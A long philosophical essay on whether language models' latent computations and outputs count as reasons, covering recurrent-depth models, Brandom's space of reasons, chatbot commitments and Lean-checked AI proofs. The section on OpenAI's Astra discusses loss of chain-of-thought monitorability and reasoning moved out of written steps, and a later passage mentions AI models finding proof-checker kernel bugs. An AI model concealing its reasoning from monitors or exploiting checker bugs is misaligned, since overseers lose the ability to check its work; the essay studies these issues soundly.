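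The premise that Mia is in the rowing club does support the answer, and it corresponds to one number in the vector. If we set that number to zero after step 1, nothing reaches the safety form. If we set the chess club's number to zero, the answer stays the same. The conclusion therefore depends on one component of the vector, much as the inference about John's marriage depended on John's contribution to Smolensky's pattern. So a state that holds three possible next steps can contain a premise even if the whole state isn't one.

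It is less certain that Coconut's vectors work like this. Every language model spreads its probability over several possible next words, so the 0.33 might reflect only that ordinary uncertainty. The later 0.87 shows that the model was not locked into "lempus", but it still had access to the original statements on every pass and may have worked out the path afresh. According to Hao and colleagues, later theoretical work showed that such vectors can encode several paths at once and that this can make them more efficient than words on certain tasks. That work establishes that the method is possible, but to show that a trained model uses it, researchers would have to remove one candidate from a vector and check that only the conclusions depending on that candidate disappeared.

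### Running the same layers again

The second mechanism adds computation before each word instead of adding steps between the question and the answer. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, call it recurrent depth, and others speak of looped transformers, after the transformer, the standard design for language models. Their model produces a word as follows:

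1. Two layers turn the text into vectors, e.
2. The model sets up a second group of vectors, s₀, filled with random numbers.
3. A block of four layers, R, combines the two to produce a new state, s₁ = R(e, s₀).
4. The same block runs again on the result, so that sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for as many rounds as the user chooses.
5. Two last layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next word.

With 32 rounds, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of rounds during training so that the model would work with few or many.

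On the same kind of school mathematics problems, the recurrent model scored 0% with one round and between 34.8% and 42.1% with 32, depending on how strictly answer format was marked. The 0% score exaggerates the benefit of extra rounds, because the model had learned to rely on many. In a fairer comparison, made early in training, an ordinary version trained on the same amount of data scored about 2% and the recurrent model about 10%, though the recurrent model did far more computation for each word. In these mathematics tests the model also saw worked examples and could write out its steps, so recurrent depth can supplement a chain of thought without replacing it.

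Geiping and colleagues compare the process to methods that start from a guess and improve it repeatedly. If that is right, the state after ten rounds may be a rough draft of the state after thirty. A draft of a conclusion is not a premise for it, even if it helps to cause the final version. But the comparison may not fit every problem, because on prompts that involve numbers, some states circle instead of settling, and the circling could be a calculation done in stages.

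### What is known about Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra used recurrent depth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) summarizes the report, which describes the use as limited. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that, according to The Information, the method resembles Geiping's and OpenAI restricts it to keep the written reasoning legible.

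OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth is roughly the number of operations a model must perform one after another to produce a word. Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra repeats layers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thinks Astra is highly likely to repeat them, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

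OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and does not mention recurrent depth. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reported that some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without written steps, but the paper's summary doesn't attribute such a change to Astra. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. OpenAI has confirmed the limit on depth and the loss of monitorability, but Astra's use of recurrent depth has still only been reported in the press. The figure of three or four rounds in the essay on Astra's recurrent architecture is its author's guess.

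Press accounts have also overstated what recurrent depth would hide. Raschka explains that looping adds computation before each word, including each word of a chain of thought. Running 32 layers twice gives a model the same depth as running 64 layers once. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer, but this is not true of Geiping's model. The more serious worry, raised by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that a developer could later increase the number of rounds until the model wrote out hardly any of its reasoning. Developers may be reluctant to do this because each extra round takes more time and, in standard implementations, more memory (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Several recent looped models use only two to four rounds.

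### Must a reason be something one can state?

Suppose a model reaches a correct answer through six vectors that nobody can put into words. On one view, these vectors cannot be reasons, because a reason needs a form that somebody could state. To support a conclusion, a premise must be something that can be true or false, that someone can deny, and that can combine with other premises. "Mia is in the rowing club" meets these requirements, but it isn't obvious what it would mean to deny (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who require sentence-like states for inference, would have grounds to agree with this view.

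The opposing view is that a state can be a reason without being in words, as long as it represents something that bears on the answer and the system uses it accordingly. Putting it into words is then only a translation for other people's benefit. Hao and colleagues come close to this view when they propose that models should reason without the constraints of language and translate their findings "only when necessary". They cite brain scans showing that language areas stay largely inactive while people reason. Geiping and colleagues hope that latent reasoning will capture kinds of human thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking and physical intuition. For example, a driver who sees that a gap in the traffic is too small has a good reason to wait, even if she couldn't state the speeds and distances.

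These examples show that people can reason without using words at the time, but not that a reason can be impossible to state. Fodor thought that people reason in an inner language quite different from English, and the brain scans are compatible with that. The driver can say "That gap is too small", which states her reason well enough for a passenger to dispute it. MYCIN didn't store its rules in English either, and translating them with its designers' templates raised no doubt that they had content.

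A mixture of candidates can be put into words, for example by saying that the chess club looks most promising and that the choir and the rowing club are also possible. That sentence is longer than an ordinary premise, but it can be true or false. To count as a translation of the vector, a sentence has to be about Mia or her clubs, and what follows from it has to match what the vector makes the model do. Reading out the vector's numbers would not be a translation in this sense, just as Lucie could not learn from the bank's list of numbers why she was a bad risk.

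### Attempts at translation

Hao and colleagues tried the simplest method, putting a vector through the part of the model that normally chooses words. For mathematics problems, the first vector often yielded possible intermediate results. If a problem required 4 × 3 × 20, for example, these might be "12" and "60". Each is a sound step on a different route to 240, so one vector would hold the beginnings of two calculations. But "60" alone is not a claim, since we can't tell from it what there are 60 of. The training also did nothing to make the vectors resemble words, so this method may miss some of their content.

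Geiping's model can turn its state into word probabilities after any round, and can stop early when another round would hardly change them. On average, it took 3.5 more rounds to stop on moral questions than on school mathematics. The probabilities after each round show how the model's prediction of the next word develops, but not the reasons for it.

Another approach is to make the vectors easier to translate. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, a method that trains a model to match its internal states, at particular steps, to those of a model that writes its reasoning. Researchers could then translate a state by finding the written step it corresponds to. Two similar states can still have different effects, so researchers would have to test the translation by changing the state. If a vector means that there are 60 apples in three boxes, and the problem has four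 such groups, changing the vector to mean 80 should change the answer from 240 to 320. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an ordinary model's activations in this way, changing a rabbit to a mouse.

If a translation passes many tests like this, the vector can count as a reason on both views. The views differ over a vector that passes every causal test anyone can devise but that nobody has been able to translate. On the first view it would be only a cause of the answer, while on the second it could still be a reason. Defenders of the second view have to explain how anyone could know that it is a reason, because researchers who cannot say what a state means also cannot check whether it supports the answer.

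## Reasons as answers a system can be asked for

Some philosophers think that having a reason for a claim depends on a speaker's position in a conversation: other people can ask her for the reason, her answer stands up to their objections, and she gives up the claim if it fails. On this view, even a perfect translation of a model's vectors would not show that the model has reasons, just as examining the wood of a chess bishop would not show why it moves diagonally.

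### The space of reasons

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that when we call someone's state knowledge, we are placing it in what he called the space of reasons, the practice of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it. A parrot might learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as any person, but a child who calls a ball red also knows that it is coloured and not green, and she can look again if somebody disagrees.

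Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's idea in the 1990s, compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score of one another's claims. To assert something is to undertake a commitment, which brings a responsibility to defend it. A speaker who can defend her claim is entitled to it, and her listeners may then use it in their own reasoning. The philosophers Bert Heinrichs and Sebastian Knell give the example of a conversation about the weather:

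1. Alice tells Bob that it will rain this afternoon. She has undertaken a commitment, and Bob may now use her claim as a premise.
2. Bob asks how she knows, so she owes him a reason. She replies that she saw the forecast this morning.
3. Bob objects that the weather looks fine and that forecasts are sometimes wrong. This puts her entitlement in doubt.
4. Alice answers that a satellite picture showed rain clouds moving quickly towards them, which restores it.
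5. Bob tells Carol that they should cancel the barbecue. If she asks why, he can refer her to Alice.

If Bob then finds out that the picture was a day old, Alice has to give another reason or take back her claim, and Bob can no longer rely on her when he talks to Carol.

What a claim supports depends on what else the speakers accept. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* repeats Brandom's example of a red berry, whose colour is a reason to think it ripe if it is a raspberry but unripe if it is a blackberry. Speakers are also committed to consequences they haven't noticed. Alice is committed to the view that washing left outside will get wet, even if she has forgotten that hers is on the line.

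By this standard, Anna's brother is entitled to claim that the shop is shut, because it is Sunday and he can give that as his reason. He is entitled to this claim even though he believes it only because he is tired.

### Tools that seem to make claims

Heinrichs and Knell asked in 2021 whether AI systems had entered the space of reasons. They noted that people already treat the outputs of such systems as claims. Amazon's recommendation of a novel amounts to telling the customer she will like it, and she may repeat the claim to a friend. Their other examples include a Go program that learned by playing against itself and a network that learned from 129,450 clinical images to classify skin lesions as well as 21 dermatologists did.

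Heinrichs and Knell conclude that AI systems can't undertake commitments and are therefore sophisticated tools. A bookseller who recommends a novel, by contrast, can explain why and discuss it with the customer after she has read it. They compare AI systems to a dog that barks when a stranger approaches. The owner may infer that she should lock the door, but she can't seriously hold the dog accountable for a false alarm. Likewise, a doctor can treat a classifier's output as evidence, much like a thermometer reading, but has to make the diagnosis and answer for it. Heinrichs and Knell doubt that the doctor can responsibly rely on the output if nobody can check how the classifier reached it.

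None of the systems they discuss in detail could hold a conversation. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and a language model can explain a recommendation, defend it and discuss the book afterwards, so the contrast with the bookseller no longer supports their conclusion. Their conclusion now depends on the claim that a player in this game has to understand itself as bound by what it has said, which takes more than producing suitable words. They accept that future machines might do this, and admit that nobody knows exactly which abilities it would require.

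Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, replies that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent an AI system from being a rational agent. On this view, any system that can play Brandom's game, by offering reasons and asking others for theirs, belongs in the space of reasons. This seems right about complexity, since Bob can accept Alice's answer about the satellite picture without examining her brain. But complexity is not Heinrichs and Knell's main objection. They could agree that any machine able to play the game belongs in the space of reasons, but deny that a machine can play it without being able to undertake commitments.

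### Following a rule or fitting a pattern

The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" makes a similar case against language models. Sambrotta (2026) reports in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* that the article relies on a distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits one. Brandom thinks people follow rules by taking part in a practice in which they treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. He denies that following a rule is just behaving regularly, since a planet's motion fits an equation but the planet can't make a mistake about where to go next. He also denies that following a rule always means consulting it, because that would lead to a regress like the Tortoise's.

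According to the article, children learn to speak in such a practice. An adult who corrects a child treats her as having made a claim that she has to put right. A language model, by contrast, learns which words tend to follow which, and further training on people's ratings only adjusts those statistics. The article concludes that models simulate assertions. Sambrotta proposes calling these simulations "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but, like an actor's promise on stage, commit nobody to anything.

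The argument from training is the weakest part of this case. Correcting a child also changes the connections in her brain, and one could describe those changes statistically too. The difference must then be that the adult treats the child as answerable for what she says. But many people treat chatbots that way when they argue with them. Brandom's followers can reply that a player must also keep score, which means tracking who has claimed what. *Asymmetric Communication* takes this line, holding that models produce candidate moves and people decide what standing those moves have. But whether a model keeps score is partly an empirical question, and a description of its training doesn't answer it.

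Another possibility is that a chatbot speaks for somebody else, as a press officer does. The article rejects this because there is usually no identifiable person for whom the chatbot speaks. Sometimes, though, there is at least a company for which it speaks. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When a Canadian tribunal heard his case in 2024, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate him.

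*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if people accept responsibility for them. This is too strict if it covers every way of learning from a machine. When the reading falls on an old barometer with a good record, its owner has a reason to expect rain, even if its maker is long dead. But responsibility matters when someone challenges a claim. If Bob repeats a claim that Alice made and Carol challenges it, he can refer her to Alice, who then has to defend it. If he got the claim from an app that nobody takes responsibility for, he can offer Carol only the app's record.

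Sambrotta's earlier paper, *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There...* (2023), goes further and makes responsibility a condition of using language at all. Medical editors and the journal *Nature* had refused to list ChatGPT as an author because it can't take responsibility for its work. Sambrotta takes them to accept that it could still contribute to science. He thinks this concedes too much, because a system that isn't answerable for its sentences doesn't understand them. He also holds that responsibility requires the possibility of reward and punishment, which today's machines can't appreciate. He doesn't think internal states would help them, and agrees with Wittgenstein that even God could not discover whom we were speaking of by looking into our minds. Companies are a puzzling case for Sambrotta's requirement, because courts hold them to their statements although a company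 feels nothing when it pays a fine.

### Reasons as the best interpretation

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett also explained reasons from an observer's point of view, but did not make accountability central. Their view, interpretivism, is that a system has beliefs and reasons if treating it as having them is the best way to make sense of what it does.

Dennett called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its next move much faster by asking what a sensible player who wanted to win would do than by studying its circuits or code. Dennett recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was a useful guide to how the program played, although the program's memory contained no such statement. If Dennett is right, wanting its queen out early can be a program's reason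 for a move without being any of its intermediate states.

Davidson set a higher standard. He argued that to work out what a speaker's words mean, interpreters have to assume that most of her beliefs are true and consistent. He also held that a creature has beliefs only if it can interpret others and understands what it is for a belief to be mistaken, which rules out a chess program. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have since argued that language models are not rational and therefore do not think. *How LLMs Might Think* replies that their argument leaves open a purely associative kind of thinking that doesn't have to be rational.

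For interpretivists, much depends on whether language models behave consistently enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as the crucial question about the models' beliefs and desires, and find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. GPT-5.2 cited a principle against intervening between equal groups, but a prediction based on that principle would have been wrong when the groups changed places. Someone who looks for reasons inside the model would conclude at most that its explanation was false, while an interpretivist would also take the failed prediction as evidence against the model having had that reason at all.

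### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any test of conversation but have no intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation of, say, one hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It prints a good reason if someone asks how it knows that it will rain, and a graceful retraction if they reply that its satellite picture is a day old.

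Nobody could build Block's machine. If the other person had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, a 20-turn conversation could go in 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different ways, and the machine would need a last reply for each. That is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He held that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers, so behaviour alone can't make a system intelligent.

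Dennett answered that because such a table is physically impossible, anything that converses this well must be doing something cleverer. This is a good defence of conversation as a test for reasons, but it doesn't show that having reasons is the same as passing the test. Marchettoni's condition faces the same problem if playing the game just means making the right moves. Brandom's followers can say that the table makes all the moves but undertakes no commitments. They then have to explain what the table lacks, which they can't learn from the conversation.

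Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, uses Block's machine to argue that we have to look inside a system. He criticizes a 2023 study in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft used tests that drew on psychology and inferred from GPT-4's answers that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski points out that when a child passes such a test, we already know that her brain is much like an adult's, so it is reasonable to explain her success as we would explain an adult's. We have no such background knowledge about a language model. He recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to unintended cues from people who knew the answers.

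The table fails partly because it follows a script. Grzankowski argues that flexibility isn't enough either, because Bender and Koller's octopus learns as it goes, yet the meaning of the messages plays no part in how it handles them. It is hard to see how meaning could affect any mechanism. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she is singing has nothing to do with it. Grzankowski adopts Dretske's solution. Suppose a brain state occurs in an animal when fruit hangs overhead, and the animal learns to reach up whenever the state occurs. The state came to control the animal's arm because it indicates fruit, so what it indicates helps to explain the reaching. Training could likewise give a network's states control over its output because of what they indicate.

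In one of his examples, John and Mary go to the shops, and the sentence stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how a small version of GPT-2 completes it with "Mary". Roughly, the network finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. The method works for other names too, so the network doesn't need a stored answer for each sentence.

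Davies's test for tacit knowledge shows what is wrong with the table. Changing one of its entries changes only one reply. The table has no state for rain that affects its advice about barbecues, umbrellas and washing, whereas a person who takes back a forecast of rain has to reconsider all three. A machine of realistic size could hardly keep such claims consistent across new conversations unless they shared causes. Playing the game of giving reasons well is therefore evidence about a system's internal states, even for someone who thinks that the game is what matters.

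### Holding a model to what it has said

Suppose a language model tells a user that rain is forecast for her party on Saturday, so she should hire a tent and ask her guests to bring boots. It also tells her that the butcher closes at noon. To be held to its claims, it would have to be consistent, retract a claim when it meets a good objection, and repair whatever depended on that claim:

| What the user does | What a committed speaker would do | How a model might fail |
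|---|---|---|
| Asks later whether washing will dry outdoors on Saturday | Say that it probably won't | Promise sunshine |
| Writes only "I don't believe you" | Keep the claim and give the reason for it | Apologise and withdraw it |
| Shows that the forecast was for last Saturday | Withdraw the claim | Insist on it |
| Asks for the final plan | Drop the tent and the boots but keep the butcher's closing time | Apologise for the forecast but leave the tent in |

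The second test matters because a model that gives way to any pressure is not responding to reasons. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related objection, based on the work of Jürgen Habermas, that chatbots adapt to what users write but do not reflect on norms and change their behavior accordingly.

Muhammad tried a small test of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025. Asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, Claude preferred regulation, partly because such companions can give "genuine comfort". Muhammad then asked it to reconsider using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, comparing AI companions with social media. Finally, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies show AI companions increase social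 withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude acknowledged that this conflicted with its earlier claims and would make a ban easier to defend, but it mostly treated the studies as hypothetical and never said it had been wrong about comfort. Muhammad concludes that Claude was better at describing a revision than at making one.

Claude's answers seem more defensible than this verdict suggests. Loaded terms are not new evidence, so they gave Claude little reason to change its answers. The studies were hypothetical, and a careful person asked to suppose something also answers conditionally. A doctor asked what she would do if aspirin turned out to be useless doesn't stop prescribing it. A fairer test would give the model evidence it had good grounds to accept, then check whether its later advice changed. Three prompts to one model also can't show how language models behave in general.

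Models have contradicted themselves more plainly in separate conversations, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did about the river and the salt flat. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, argues that models may succeed in referring to things and still produce false or unstable propositions. A person who contradicted themselves as Gemini did would have to take something back. But Gemini gave each answer without any record of the other, so it is unclear whether one speaker contradicted itself or two speakers disagreed. Muhammad treats the model as a single speaker throughout one exchange, which is how most users see it. If commitments last only as long as a conversation, nobody can hold a model today to what it claimed yesterday.

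### MYCIN and people by the same standard

When a doctor asked MYCIN for its reasons, it always cited the rules it had used. Its reply "You said so" attributed a premise to the doctor who had supplied it. But MYCIN could not respond if a doctor challenged a rule itself, and only its developers could withdraw one.

Doyle's truth maintenance system did better at retraction and repair. When its evidence changed, it withdrew the beliefs that had lost their support and kept the rest, as the last two tests in the table require. Few people would say it had undertaken commitments. If it hadn't, a system can pass those two tests without being a player in Brandom's sense, and a language model that passed all four might not be one either.

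People often do worse than Doyle's program. Muhammad considers the objection that they forget what they have said, overlook contradictions and cover their reversals with vague talk of nuance. He grants that the standard is strict. But Brandom's account concerns what speakers owe one another, and speakers who fail to meet an obligation still have it. If Alice has forgotten her forecast, Bob can remind her of it, ask her to explain herself and trust her less next time. A user can remind a chatbot too, but when its mistake has cost her money, she complains to the company.

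Asking for retractions can also reveal what a belief rests on. Suppose the village shop starts opening on Sundays. Anna's brother then loses the reason he gave his neighbour and is no longer entitled to say the shop is shut. If he is still too tired to walk there, he will probably think of another reason to believe it is shut.

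## Proofs that can be checked whatever produced them

When Anna's brother argues that the shop is shut because it is Sunday, a neighbour can check this against a calendar and the opening hours without asking how he came to believe it. Mathematicians often check claims in the same way. Srinivasa Ramanujan, who filled notebooks with formulas in the early twentieth century, said that a goddess had shown him some of them in dreams. Others later proved most of the formulas and found that a few were wrong.

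The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this distinction in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery covers how someone came upon an idea, which he left to psychologists. In the context of justification, philosophers defend the idea by reconstructing the reasoning so that each step supports the next, even if nobody had the thoughts in that order. A proof written after Ramanujan's death can therefore justify his formula even though it was not his reason for believing it.

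### How Lean checks a step

A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows the rules of logic. Unlike the Logic Theorist, it doesn't have to find the proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics.

Lean treats a proposition as a type of object and a proof of it as an object of that type. A proof of "if P then Q", for instance, is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one can proceed as follows:

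1. Take any proof of "P and Q" and call it h. It is a pair, whose first part proves P and whose second part proves Q.
2. Make a new pair from the same parts in the opposite order.
3. Submit it to Lean's kernel, a small program that every proof has to pass. The kernel works out that the new pair proves "Q and P", which matches the statement, and accepts it.

If the author forgets to swap the parts, the pair proves "P and Q" instead of "Q and P", and the kernel rejects the proof because the types don't match. It would reject the same proof whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it.

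The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, that AI-written Lean code needs further tests. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists Buzzard's four questions. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematics? Does Lean accept the code without errors? Is that theorem the one the code proves? And does the proof take advantage of a kernel bug? The third question matters in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that in about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

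Kernel bugs are also a concern. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, since two independent programs are unlikely to have the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

### A checker, nine readers and some arithmetic

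On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day. The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, both combine n! products, but the determinant subtracts half of them. These subtractions allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

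The new proofs establish that no such shortcut exists for the permanent if a computer may only add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that by Anthropic's proof the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), taking logarithms to base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n however large k is.

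Anthropic published a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean. Faisal reported in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) that no human mathematician had yet checked the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson nevertheless wrote the next day, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), that the Lean versions certify both proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. The paper also gives people an argument to study, and Fortnow could already outline it. The proof divides into two cases, one of which uses diagonalisation, among the oldest methods in the field.

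In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and people checked the proof. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, so that for any fixed ε above zero it eventually stays below n^(1+ε). The model proved that for some fixed ε above zero there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, which refutes the conjecture however small ε is. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues verified the proof, simplified it and calculated one value of ε that works, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

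Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, knew the relevant number theory and soon convinced himself from the steps of the proof that it was correct. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, wrote that he lacked the background to assess it in detail. He has to rely largely on colleagues who understand the steps. Neither needs to know how the model found the proof. The model had used a slightly more awkward kind of number system than necessary, and the nine couldn't tell why. One line in its chain of thought mentions possible "nuisances" with the simpler kind, but the proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether that was the model's real reason.

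Anyone with patience can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the model Claude Fable in July 2026. The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If this is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture states, another map of the same kind can undo the first. Fable's map turns x, y and z into:

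- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. At the second point, xy is −3/2, and the first line comes to (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two lines come to 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirms the result with the proof checker Isabelle.

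The formulas don't show how Fable found them. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map looks like a "massive miracle", because about 1,300 coefficients in its determinant all have to cancel, and that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. He can explain part of the miracle. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, and it sends three points to the same place because a cubic with three different linear factors splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for another step. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas but not their coefficients. The arithmetic is enough to prove the conjecture false, even though it doesn't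 explain why such a map exists.

### Proofs that no person can take in

Long before language models did, symbolic programs produced proofs that were hard to grasp. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof depended on a computer checking well over a thousand arrangements of regions.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, meaning look it over and see that it works, but nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem. Accepting the theorem therefore required evidence that the machine had worked properly, much as accepting a laboratory result does. He imagined Martian mathematicians so impressed by a genius called Simon that they came to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that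 appealing to a computer has the same form, but that we have better grounds for trusting computers.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that the proof checker Coq could verify. Mathematicians could now trust a small general program instead of Appel and Haken's special-purpose ones, but they still couldn't survey the proof. They also rely on other people's proofs that they haven't surveyed themselves. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several major theorems in his own field and trusts their authors and readers. Tymoczko could answer that in those cases somebody has at least followed the steps.

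In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a far longer proof. They asked whether one can colour each whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, and the proof that all of them fail takes up about 200 terabytes.

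The proof starts from simple statements, such as "3, 4 and 5 are not all red". A checker can confirm that each new line is a legitimate step from earlier ones and that the last line is a contradiction. The lines are the kind of symbolic expressions that classical AI took to be reasons, and together they justify the conclusion. Yet no person could read them all, and they don't explain why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

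The Riemann hypothesis implies a precise limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate. It now has a proof, which is also too long to take in. Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, produced with Claude. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at ten pages a day would take 68 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after two tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement and several independent checkers had accepted it. Aaronson predicts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

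Even a proof short enough for a person to check can be hard to understand. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step, but when his supervisor asked for the intuition behind it, he couldn't give any.

### When opacity is harmless

Eamon Duede applied Reichenbach's distinction to neural networks in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023). Many philosophers had argued that scientists can't base knowledge on systems whose workings they don't understand. Duede replied that this depends on how scientists use the output. If a network only suggests where to look, and scientists justify the result by other means, the network's opacity doesn't weaken that justification.

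One of his examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians describe a knot with various numbers, some of which come from its geometry. The signature is one that doesn't. In 2021 a network learned to predict the signature from the geometric numbers, and researchers found that its predictions depended mainly on three of them. The mathematicians then conjectured a formula relating these three to the signature. The formula was false for some knots, so they corrected it and proved the new version. The network's success gave them a reason to investigate, but it is the proof that justifies the theorem.

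In the 2026 cases the models wrote the proofs as well as finding the results, which goes further than Duede's example. His argument still applies as long as someone or something else can check the proofs. It gives no reassurance when the output is itself the justification, as when a doctor operates only because a classifier reported cancer.

A valid proof stays valid whatever else is true, so a checker needs only the proof and the rules. A medical argument can have true premises and sensible steps and still fail because it omits one fact about the patient. A language model that writes out its medical reasoning therefore doesn't give a reader everything needed to check it. Doyle's truth maintenance system could withdraw permission for tetracycline when a nurse entered the patient's age, but nobody could have learned from the earlier justification that she was seven. The reader has to trust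 that whoever produced the argument looked for the relevant facts and didn't leave out inconvenient ones. Faithfulness is therefore important in a model's written reasoning, though it hardly matters for a proof in Lean.

Even without a checker, later events can sometimes show whether a system's answer was right. A biopsy, for example, can show whether a classifier was right about a lesion. But if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that he would commit another crime, nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

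### Track records and reasons

Where no checker exists, people often rely on a track record. *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), another of Fortnow's posts, asks whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because air travel has a strong safety record. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. On this view, called reliabilism, an opaque classifier that is nearly always right could justify a diagnosis.

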